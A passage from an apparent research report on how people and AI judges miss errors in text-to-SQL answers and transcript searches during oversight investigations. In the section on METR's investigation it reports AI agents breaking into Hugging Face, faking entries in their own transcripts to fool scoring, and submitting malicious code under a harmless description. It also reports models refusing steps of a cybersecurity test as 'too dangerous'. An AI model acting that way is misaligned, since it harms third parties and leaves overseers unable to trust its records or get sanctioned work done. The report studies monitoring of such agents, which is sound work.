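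Virk and Liu then tried to find out why people missed so much. The AI's decisions may have been hard to pick out of a paragraph, or readers may not have been able to think of what the AI could have done instead. In a second survey, 18 new participants reviewed fresh analyses of the same eight tasks. Half of the analyses set out the method in separate steps, and the other half also listed two alternatives beside each step.

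When the page showed the method in steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When it also showed alternatives, four of nine noticed. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The same is true of the gap between eight of nine and the earlier five of ten. The alternatives had no consistent effect on the other tasks. Participants who saw them found more flaws on four tasks and fewer on three, and most of the additional flaws were unrelated to the alternatives shown. Some people recognised that an alternative was better than the AI's choice and some did not, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

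These were open-ended reviews of complex analyses, so they don't give a catch rate comparable to the students' 48%. But they do rule out one explanation for that figure, that people miss errors only because nobody has warned them or given them a reason to look.

### People who know SQL

An organisation might try to avoid the problem by giving the tool only to people who can read its queries. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared two groups of ten people. The participants were data analysts, business intelligence professionals and graduate students, and all knew at least basic SQL. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints. One group wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake, a commercial database platform, and the other used a commercial text-to-SQL tool running on GPT-4o.

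The study exists in two versions with opposite results. In the first, from November 2025, the tool's users got 75% of the questions right and the people writing queries by hand got 50%. In the current version, the tool's users got 46% right and the others 64%. Ipeirotis and Zheng explain the change in an appendix. In December 2025 they decided to recalculate every result from the raw data, and they could not trace the original accuracy figures to any graded answers. They also could not find a reliable record of the questionnaire behind the first version's claims that the tool increased trust and reduced workload, so they removed those claims. They then graded every submitted query by running it.

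They also compared BIRD's 12 reference answers with the questions that participants saw. One answer belonged to a different question. It named the country with the lowest inflation, but participants were asked for the country whose citizens had the lowest purchasing power. Correcting this changed ten grades. Jin and Zhu found this kind of mistake throughout BIRD.

Ipeirotis and Zheng have dropped their earlier figures of 75% against 50%, and only the current figures are based on graded answers. In the current figures, people using the tool were 18 points less accurate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse to 2 points better, so the study doesn't show that the tool reduced accuracy. A single session in which the tool timed out accounts for about four of the 18 points. The tool's users were also about 31% faster, so both groups produced a similar number of correct answers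 per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

Eleven participants made usable recordings of themselves thinking aloud. The final answer was wrong in 10 of the 23 tasks during which the tool's users said something approving, and in 26 of the 75 during which people writing queries by hand did. Tasks with an approving remark were not detectably more likely to end in a right answer in either group. Expressions of confusion were more informative. The tool's users got 31% of tasks right when they voiced confusion and 67% when they didn't, while people writing by hand got 57% and 88% right. These numbers come from few people, and some of the approving remarks were about an intermediate step. Still, a supervisor should give little weight to an analyst's statement that a number looks right, and should follow up when the analyst is puzzled.

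The study did not record how often the tool offered a wrong query and the user fixed it. Ipeirotis and Zheng call this their main open question. They propose to answer it by placing known wrong answers among real ones, and to repeat the work with people who cannot read the query at all.

### Wrong advice in other kinds of work

Average accuracy can hide automation bias, because people who copy a good tool will do better on average than they did alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, avoided this problem by separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Their questions covered general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. They selected the ones on which the AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, and compared people who answered alone with people who first saw the model's two most likely answers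 and a brief explanation of each.

On the 122 test questions, seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.213). Xu, Dahmani and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. That seems a little strong, because people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they had done alone. But the people who saw the AI's answers added almost nothing to its accuracy, which a review is meant to improve. They tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious tasks, some used the AI's suggestion as a shortcut.

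Experts do better on familiar tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their results overall, but sometimes an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer because the AI's estimate was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of these reversals at about 7% and cite a review of other medical studies in which it ranged from 6% to 11%.

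The 7% counts correct opinions that pathologists formed from the image and then gave up. Comparing it with the 52% of wrong answers that Rai's students accepted doesn't show that the problem is seven times smaller among professionals, because an analyst who asks how many of 6,000 incidents were serious usually has no opinion to give up. In the pathology study, experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI, which suggests that they are more likely to resist bad advice. Time pressure did not make experts give up correct opinions more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

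### Why wrong answers get through

Checking an answer takes far more work than asking for it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, and one common method was to compare it with other online sources. That method works for a fact such as the capital of a country, but not for the number of serious incidents in a private register, which no website lists. To check that number, the analyst has to return to the records, which is the work they used the tool to avoid.

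The students also spent little time on each answer, 24 seconds on average. Those who took longer generally judged more accurately, especially on hard questions. This may be partly because careful people are both slower and more accurate. But among students who saw only the confidence score, those who took longer did worse, probably because they had nothing useful to study. The scores were above 95% for most answers, right or wrong.

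A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer harder to notice by giving the reader something plausible to agree with. One of the students wrote, "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning." An explanation can have this effect even when every step in it is true. The query that miscounted system A's serious incidents could be accurately described as matching each incident with its follow-up actions, keeping the incidents for system A that are rated high or critical, and counting the different incidents. This sounds sensible. To notice the error, the reader has to know that "matching" discards any incident without a follow-up action, which requires the knowledge of SQL that the plain-English explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

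Attention also fades. Over the 30 questions, students who saw only the confidence score and those who read the full steps spent less and less time on each answer and became less accurate. The middle group, who saw the score and the influential words, slowed down and improved. Rai and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of explanation keeps people engaged. They may be right, but the middle group's overall accuracy was no better than the others', so the benefit would have to appear over a longer period than the experiment covered.

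A visible failure can briefly make people more attentive. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, placed silent defects among the agents' work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, better text-to-SQL tools would give analysts fewer prompts to look closely, because they fail visibly less often.

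Participants in that study who missed a silent defect often reported high confidence, and seeing the outcomes of the previous round did not lower it. Most analysts never see such outcomes, because an undetected error produces no feedback.

### When errors become rare

An analyst whose tool is wrong 43% of the time soon learns to be suspicious. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, the same analyst could work a whole day without meeting an error, and would probably catch a smaller share of the errors that did occur. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

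*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that annotators, who sort items into categories to produce data for AI systems, missed a larger share of the targets they were looking for and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

Adding more annotators did not help in that condition because majority voting improves a group's catch rate only when each member catches more than half of the targets. If each of three people independently misses 55% of the targets, at least two will miss a given target 57% of the time, so a majority vote does slightly worse than one person. Rai's students fell just short of half, catching 48%.

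Indirect evidence also suggests that people rely more on a tool that rarely fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Relying more on a better tool is sensible, and the experiment did not test whether people caught errors. But ten examples were enough to change how much people relied on the tool, and a tool with a 5% error rate has a 60% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row.

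A more accurate tool is still preferable, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Out of 100 answers from the students' model, about 43 would be wrong, and the reviewer would miss about 23 of those. A tool with a 10% error rate would give only 10 wrong answers, so fewer errors would get through even if the reviewer caught none of them. But because of the prevalence effect, a catch rate measured on an old tool may not hold for a more accurate one. If an organisation replaces a tool that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time, undetected errors will probably fall by less than three-quarters, and those that remain may be of a kind that people find harder to see.

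### From students and marketers to investigators

None of these experiments used investigators, who differ from the participants in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. An investigator usually knows the subject, has documents that may contradict a wrong number, and will have to answer for the finding. Rai's students received one course credit and worked with unfamiliar databases. An investigator who has read the incident files could well notice that a count of 3 leaves out an incident described in a memo. Noticing such omissions would raise the catch rate, and the pathology results on experience suggest that this might happen.

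Other features of the students' experiment made errors easier to catch than they are at work. Participants knew that judging answers was their whole task, and they learned after each answer whether they had judged it correctly. Errors were also common. The model was weak even for 2024, with 57.9% execution accuracy on Spider. Rai and colleagues chose it to get a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, and some of its mistakes may have been obvious to anyone. Newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds, such as choosing the wrong table, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch, although none of these experiments tested that.

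The number of people can also make the catch rate seem more precise than it is. Ninety-seven students judging 13 wrong answers makes 1,261 judgements, which is plenty for estimating how people respond to those errors, but 13 errors are few for estimating how people respond to silent errors in general. Thirteen errors of a different kind, such as dropped rows instead of wrong columns, might have given a catch rate of 30% or 65%.

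The figure of 48% is therefore a poor constant to use in a risk calculation. The studies support a rougher assumption, that an analyst who reads only the answer and its explanation will miss about half of the wrong answers, and perhaps many more when errors are rare. Students, business users and people who know SQL all performed poorly, on different tasks and with different models, so the result is unlikely to come from one weak experiment. Without a local measurement, it would be imprudent to assume that analysts who check answers this way will catch more than half of the wrong ones.

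### Unable to check, or unwilling

Analysts may miss a wrong answer because they can't recognise it or because they don't try hard enough. An organisation needs to know which before it decides whether to train them in SQL or give them more time and incentive to check.

There is evidence that analysts miss wrong answers both because they can't recognize them and because they don't make the effort to check. Virk and Liu's participants struggled to judge the alternatives despite a warning and a financial incentive, which suggests inability. Rai's students who read the full steps spent twice as long as the others without catching more errors. Their general willingness to trust machines, measured by a questionnaire, did not predict how well they judged, though it might have if misplaced trust were the main cause. Other evidence points to a lack of effort. Virk and Liu noticed that some participants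 had no appetite for the details of the method and wanted visual summaries with recommendations. And if people resolve half of the silent defects just after a visible failure but almost none a little later, a loss of ability cannot explain the drop.

Analysts often lack the information to notice a wrong answer, rather than the skill or effort. Rai's students saw only a few sample rows of each table, as most users of a large database would. One complained that it was hard to judge the system's answer without already knowing the right one.

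Reviewers who are able to check the AI's figures but don't can benefit from more time, fewer figures to review, or a rule that they write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. People who cannot judge the method need either something else to judge, such as the list of records behind the number, or a colleague who can read the query. Several research teams have built interfaces to help them, with mixed results.

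An organisation can find out which problem it has by telling an analyst who missed a seeded error that the answer is wrong, then asking the analyst to find out why. If the analyst finds the fault within minutes, the first review was too hasty. If the analyst still cannot find it, the next step is to provide the underlying records and ask again. In the incident register, someone who knows that the count of 3 is wrong could study the four plain-English steps for an hour without finding the fault, but would quickly see from the list of counted incidents that number 4 is missing.

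## What undetected errors do to an oversight or safety investigation

If reviewers catch half of the wrong answers, the share of wrong answers in a report falls by much less than half, because reviewers also reject right answers. And a finding usually rests on several answers, any of which could be wrong.

### From the catch rate to the share of wrong answers

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 (20%) wrong, and its users judge answers as well as the students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues, who caught 47.66% of the wrong answers and rejected 29.84% of the right ones. The users would reject about 95 wrong answers and 239 right ones. Of the 666 answers they accept, about 105, or 15.7%, would be wrong.

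The earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong leads to the same result. With a 5% error rate and the same reviewers, it gives 3.8%.

Review multiplies the ratio of wrong answers to right ones by (1 − c) / (1 − f), where c is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. For the students this factor is 0.75, so their review lowers the ratio by only a quarter, whether the tool is good or bad. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones has a factor of 1, which means the review adds delay without improving the ratio.

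The formula assumes that analysts set rejected answers aside. In practice they will often reword the question and try again. If the tool makes the same mistake each time, and the analyst judges each attempt afresh, they will accept some of the wrong answers they first rejected. With the 20% tool, one retry raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 15.7% to 17.5%. If the analyst keeps asking until every answer seems acceptable, that share returns to 20%.

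### Findings that need several answers

A finding that a company neglected its serious incidents might depend on ten answers: the number of serious incidents and the number with follow-up, for each of five systems. If each accepted answer has a 15.7% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. The table gives the same calculation for other tools and for a much better reviewer.

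| Tool's error rate | No review | Reviewer like the students | Reviewer who catches 90% and wrongly rejects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 6% |
| 10% | 65% | 55% | 12% |
| 20% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

An error in one of the ten answers doesn't always change the conclusion. If the queries show that a company followed up 12 of its 240 serious incidents, it neglected most of them even if the true total is 250. But some findings depend on a sequence of queries in which each one selects the records for the next. If the first query is meant to find the systems that handle personal data and misses one, every later query can be correct and still cover the wrong set of systems. Losses also compound. If three successive filters each keep 90% of the relevant records they receive, only about 73% remain at the end.

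### Errors with a common cause

Errors in the ten answers will tend to cluster, because the queries may all use the same definition of "serious" or the same join. If the only possible error is a misunderstanding that makes all ten answers wrong, the chance that the finding contains an error falls from 82% to 15.7%, but a finding with any errors then has ten.

A finding is also harder to question when every query behind it contains the same error. Independent errors tend to produce figures that don't fit together, such as quarterly counts that don't add up to the annual total. When every query omits the critical incidents, the quarterly counts still add up. An investigator who takes this as confirmation has only checked that the tool made the same choice each time.

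Some conclusions remain correct when the same error affects every figure being compared. If critical incidents make up a quarter of serious incidents every year, a filter that omits them makes each year's count a quarter too low but leaves the year-to-year percentage change correct. If the company only began using the rating "critical" in 2026, the same filter will show an improvement that year that never happened. Someone has to know the history of the records to tell which case applies.

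### When a query finds nothing

"No cases found" is the result of a generated query that is most vulnerable to error. An investigator can prove that a company had at least one serious incident without follow-up by finding a single genuine record, which a reader can open and check. A finding that there were no such incidents gives the reader no record to check, and it is reliable only if the query searched the right tables for the right values over the right period and the records are complete.

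Several of the silent errors described earlier, such as a filter on a value that doesn't exist, also produce a count of zero. Having many cases in the database does little to prevent this. A search that independently finds each case 70% of the time would miss all of three cases only 2.7% of the time, but a search that filters on a misspelled value misses every case, however many there are.

How much a zero should reassure an investigator depends on what they believed beforehand. Let p be the chance, before the search, that at least one case exists, and m the chance that the query returns nothing even if cases do exist. After a zero, the chance that cases exist is

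pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose m, the chance that a query returns zero when cases exist, is 10%. If the investigator initially saw a 50% chance that cases existed, a zero lowers it to 9%. If a credible complaint had made the investigator 90% sure, a zero lowers the chance only to 47%. A faulty query is then about as likely an explanation for the zero as a mistaken complaint, so the investigator should not close the file.

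A null finding can be phrased without the word "no". "Every incident was followed up" means the query found no incident without follow-up. A compliance rate of 100% and a statement that two groups do not differ are also null findings. Reports often present such findings as good news, which makes people less likely to recheck them.

A correct query can also return zero results for an event that happened but was never recorded. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of the logs that AI agents produce and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence.

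### Results that match expectations

People tend to recheck a number that surprises them and accept one that doesn't. Researchers who test AI systems do this too, often with good results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI models scored unexpectedly low. The low scores led the researchers to check the records, where they found that the models had sometimes declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". The researchers would have had no reason to look if the models had refused just as often but their scores had been unremarkable.

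In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues re-examined a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service. They started with the tasks that nearly every AI agent failed and those that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. When those were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A search that starts from failures is more likely to find tasks that agents failed undeservedly than tasks they passed when they shouldn't have.

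Checking surprising results more closely than expected ones can turn random errors into a bias. Suppose an investigator expects few incidents, and a tool gives 20 wrong counts, ten too high and ten too low. The high counts look odd, so the investigator catches eight of them but only two of the low ones. This 50% catch rate is about as good as in the experiments, but eight of the ten remaining errors are now too low. An investigator who expects many incidents will produce the opposite bias. Neither will notice, because the remaining wrong counts are close to what they expected.

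### Searching the transcripts of AI systems

In investigations of AI systems, a search can go wrong in a second way. A single test can produce thousands of transcripts, each recording what an AI agent received, wrote and did during a task. An investigator describes a behaviour in plain language, such as "the agent tried to hide what it did", and an AI model reads each transcript and flags those that match the description.

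When a search's only instruction is the investigator's own sentence, no one can check the search by reading the query, because the uncertainty lies in how the model interprets that sentence. Transluce, the research lab behind the transcript-analysis tool Docent, notes in its documentation that people can recognise behaviours such as cheating more easily than they can define them, and that AI judges interpret criteria literally.

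Transluce's Docent now combines both kinds of search. Some steps query a database, and in others a model reads what the query returned. If the query misses some of the relevant transcripts, the model never reads them and can't make up for the gap by reading the rest carefully.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts show the behaviour. The model finds 70% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
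|---|---|---|
| 20 real cases | 14 | 6 |
| 9,980 other transcripts | about 100 | about 9,880 |

Only 14 of the roughly 114 flagged transcripts (12%) are real cases. An investigator who reports the number of flags as the number of cases overstates the true total almost sixfold. The model labelled 98.9% of the transcripts correctly, which a vendor might advertise as its accuracy, but a model that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate.

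The false alarms are tedious but manageable, because a person can read the 114 flagged transcripts, or at least the flagged parts. If reviewers judged the flags only as well as the students judged answers, they would keep about 10 of the 14 real cases and 52 of the 100 false alarms. They should do better, since the evidence is in front of them. The six missed cases are a harder problem because they are scattered among almost 9,900 unflagged transcripts, and even estimating how many there are takes a large random sample.

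The missed cases may also be the worst ones, because an agent that openly describes its plan to cheat is easier to find than one that doesn't. Dubois and colleagues write that AI scanners show promising results for some signals, such as explicit signs that an agent is gaming its test, and contrast these with subtler signals.

### Published tests of transcript tools

Developers and researchers usually report precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the tool finds. In the example above, precision is 12% and recall is 70%. Precision depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were real cases, the same model would have a precision of 95%, so precision measured on a test with many real cases is a poor guide to precision in a search for rare ones.

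Two of the published tests involve Docent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, used it to label behaviours, such as whether agents followed instructions, and people then checked 31 to 49 of the labelled runs on each of three benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues compared two AI judges in Docent with their own manual review. In a third test, from *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled records of how people adapt reusable instructions for AI agents, and human auditors checked a random sample.

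| Source | AI model or test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | three benchmarks | 87%, 94% and 100% | not measured |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | 66% | 92% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 96% |
| *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* | AI labels against human audit | 95.9% | 83.9% |

The first row has the best precision figures, but even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a false-alarm share of up to 11%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* leaves out recall because false alarms are much easier to check than misses when transcripts are long and complex. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a behaviour occurs, but an investigator who wants to report that something did not happen needs to know recall.

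In the last row, the AI agent left out more than four correct labels for every false one it added. A person who reviewed only the labels it added would have thought it nearly perfect.

Recall is also easy to overestimate. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to check a balanced selection from each class. An investigator following this advice might read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts from the 10,000. The flagged ones will contain about six real cases and the unflagged ones most likely none. The tool would then appear to have found all six real cases in the sample, although its true recall is 70%. The recall calculation has to correct for the different sampling rates, because the sample contains almost half of the flagged transcripts but only one in 200 of the others.

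For rare safety incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to minimise misses, because people can easily weed out false alarms. This is sound advice when there are few flags. If a broader criterion raised recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, reviewers would have to find 18 real cases among 517 flags. With only about one real case in every 29 flags, the prevalence effect would probably cause reviewers to miss some of the cases the model had found.

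Simple keyword searches are easier to understand than AI judges, but they can perform very badly. In a guide that uses the open-source tool Inspect Scout, Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed other clear ones because the models used varied language. They then wrote a scanner that had an AI model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to check a sample of the transcripts a scanner did not flag, and to repeat the validation whenever they change the model.

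Using several AI judges does not reliably solve this problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on 100 records of agents using tools. It measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best of three AI judges scored 0.54, a majority vote of all three scored 0.41, and a simple text-matching rule scored −0.01. The uncertainty ranges for the vote and the best judge overlap, so the vote may not be worse. If it is, the judges may have shared mistakes, or the other two may have been weak. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, so an investigator's choice of model and wording can greatly affect how closely an AI judge matches human annotators.

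Anthropic's tool Clio groups large numbers of conversations by topic so that analysts can see broad patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. They caution that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the *absence*" of a behaviour and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations. They used it to find gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Those misses had a common cause, and analysts would not have found them by reading more of the conversations that the classifiers did flag.

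### How METR searched OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes in unusual detail how three outside researchers searched the records. The researchers had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

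The first difficulty was getting the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for likely signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web domain and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To test the selection, the researchers took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the first selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

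OpenAI then searched for a single piece of text, the location of the agents' main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The researchers drew another 100 random messages from the board. This time their AI assistant found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in the new set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a little stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 94.6%. The test also can't show how much the agents communicated elsewhere, because every sampled message came from the board. To assess communication elsewhere, the researchers relied on scans of the transcripts and an estimate from OpenAI.

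The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of 12 sweeps, the model read every transcript to look for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. Other AI agents analysed the results and wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the researchers had time to read.

AI agents wrote most of the search patterns (regexes) that sorted the messages into types, such as questions and results. The researchers looked at samples of what the patterns had and had not matched, but they "did not have time to inspect each regex in detail" and so weren't fully confident that the patterns worked as intended. They were experts who could read the code, but without time to check all of it closely, they were in much the same position as an analyst who can't read it.

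The researchers found several errors, some of them late. An AI agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not realise this for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. A later sweep specifically for tampering led the researchers to at least 96 transcripts with such fakes, but it missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

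The wording of the criterion also changed the results. Under a narrow reading, at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other attempts to fool the scoring system. Either figure could be a fair answer to how many agents wanted to tamper with the evidence.

The researchers also worried that errors might be biased in one direction. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI's summary did not make the deception clear. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them.

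METR words its null findings cautiously. It found no sign that an agent had deliberately triggered a reset of its own workspace, but a successful reset would have erased recent entries from the agent's transcript, including some of the evidence of the reset. METR had some confidence in the finding because agents had left a long history of failed attempts on the message board.

### An AI screen of government contracts

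The best-documented public-sector case among these is an analogy, because the AI read documents instead of writing a query. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, used an AI tool to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the instructions, both written by the engineer Sahil Lavingia. The instructions told the model to mark for cancellation anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and the tool marked internet service as cancellable. According to ProPublica, neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to judge what directly supported patient care.

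ProPublica's investigation, which Truthout republished, found that the tool also got basic facts wrong. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, or over $34 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The repeated value is easy to notice in a sorted list, but someone looking at one contract at a time would see only a plausible price.

Lavingia told ProPublica that the department cancelled no contracts "without human review". He passed on a list with the contracts marked for cancellation at the top, and others decided what to do with it. Automation bias could do harm in this arrangement, but nobody has published how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewers caught. Many people inside the department said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

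The department's records of the cancellations were unreliable too. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs had identified 655 cancelled contracts, while the department's earlier lists contained dozens fewer and had significant errors. Anyone who measured the effect by querying those lists would have got a wrong answer, even with a correct query. Two senators cited ProPublica's reporting on the AI tool when they asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

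Neither the contract screen nor METR's investigation is a documented case of a generated query misleading an official investigation. In the first, a model misread documents. In the second, the researchers caught some of the errors and disclosed that others probably remained. The lack of a documented case from these two examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because undetected errors do not appear in reports. Outsiders are unlikely to find these errors unless investigators publish their queries along with their findings, as METR did with many of its search patterns.

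## Fixing what the question means before a query is written

An expert can check what a published query counted, but if the question had several meanings, the expert can't tell whether the query used the one the investigator intended. Suppose an investigator asks for an online shop's most popular state. Texas has 900 orders worth $40,000 and Ohio has 300 orders worth $90,000. A query that counts orders returns Texas, a query that adds up their value returns Ohio, and both queries are valid. Only the investigator can say which one answers the question, and doing so takes no knowledge of SQL.

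A second AI model may not reveal that a question is ambiguous, because both models may default to the same reading. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions with two possible readings. On questions where at least five models had a preference, 94% of those models preferred the same reading.

### When a query measures the wrong thing

*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) uses the term "operationalization failure" for a query that runs successfully and uses the right tables and columns, but whose calculation does not faithfully represent the concept in the question. The error is in the threshold, the formula, the treatment of time or the official criterion.

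In one of Mahmud and Kandogan's examples, a user asks for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, but the query ranks them by total fatalities. An intersection with 4 deaths in 800 collisions would rank above one with 3 deaths in 100 collisions, even though its rate is 0.5% and the other's is 3%. Their corrected query divides deaths by collisions, but a traffic engineer might want deaths per million vehicles instead. Dividing by collisions also gives a rate of 100% to an intersection whose only collision was fatal, so the question should also set a minimum number of collisions.

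They sorted the 153 failures they found into five types.

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A comparative word became an arbitrary threshold | 28% | "Severe collisions" became those with at least ten people injured |
| A process over time became a single moment | 26% | "Sustained negative balance" became any balance below zero |
| The query guessed an official definition from the data | 19% | "Reportable incident" became a severity cut-off |
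| A column stood in for something it does not measure | 14% | "Most demanding job titles" became the most frequent ones |
| The calculation was invalid | 13% | "Total amount paid back" counted the original loan twice |

Mahmud and Kandogan wrote the 236 questions and judged the queries themselves, and their agent used GPT-4o, so the failure rate of 65% is a poor guide to current tools. They found a similar rate, 68%, on 130 difficult BIRD questions that other people had written. A better model may well avoid the invalid calculations, but it cannot determine what "reportable" means if the definition is in a regulation that nobody has given it.

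### What people leave out of their questions

Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, asked 80 students on an information management course to solve problems, such as choosing a research collaborator, by typing questions for an imaginary database. The students read a short description of its contents but did not see the schema. Their 887 questions averaged just under ten words. Of these, 321 (36%) had a single clear translation into SQL. Another 434 (49%) were ambiguous. For example, the "five top paid departments" could be those with the highest total pay or the highest average. The remaining 132 (15%) could not be translated, mostly because the students had asked for something the database did not contain, such as readers' ratings.

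Lectures on databases and SQL made no visible difference to the share of clear questions, which was 36.5% before the lectures and 35.6% after. About two-thirds of the students in the first round said they already knew something about databases and SQL.

Some of the ambiguities would not have led to a wrong number. In 139 questions, the student did not specify which columns to show, such as a publication's title or its year, which seldom changes a count. Another 166 lacked context that a real tool might have had, such as the user's own research keywords. The 137 questions with an unclear filter, such as "old" or "new" employees with no cut-off date, are more worrying for an investigator.

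Dörschner and colleagues also report anecdotally that participants generally could not repair ambiguous questions themselves. Experts overlook meanings too. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, built a benchmark of ambiguous questions and listed every reasonable reading of each. When they rechecked their lists, they found errors in more than 60% of the questions, including readings they had missed. In one question, about "the total revenue for each nation in 1995", revenue can be before or after discounts and can include or exclude returned goods. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and any of four dates could determine whether a sale falls in 1995. Together these choices allow 32 different queries.

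### Writing the question down first

Since a general intention to be precise is unlikely to be enough, it helps to have a fixed list of things to decide. Before running anything, the investigator writes down:

- the unit counted, such as incidents, people or follow-up actions
- the population, including the exact meaning of any word such as "serious"
- the period, with the time zone and the date that decides whether a record falls within it
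- the exclusions
- the treatment of missing values
- the expected range of the answer, with the reason for it.

Naming only the measure leaves too many choices open. In the experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents received a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but still had to choose how to clean the data and handle missing values.

Suppose the question is "How many serious incidents did system A have in March?" Suppose also that the register's five incidents at system A all happened that month, as did a sixth that has no severity rating yet. A specification could look like this.

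| Item | Entry |
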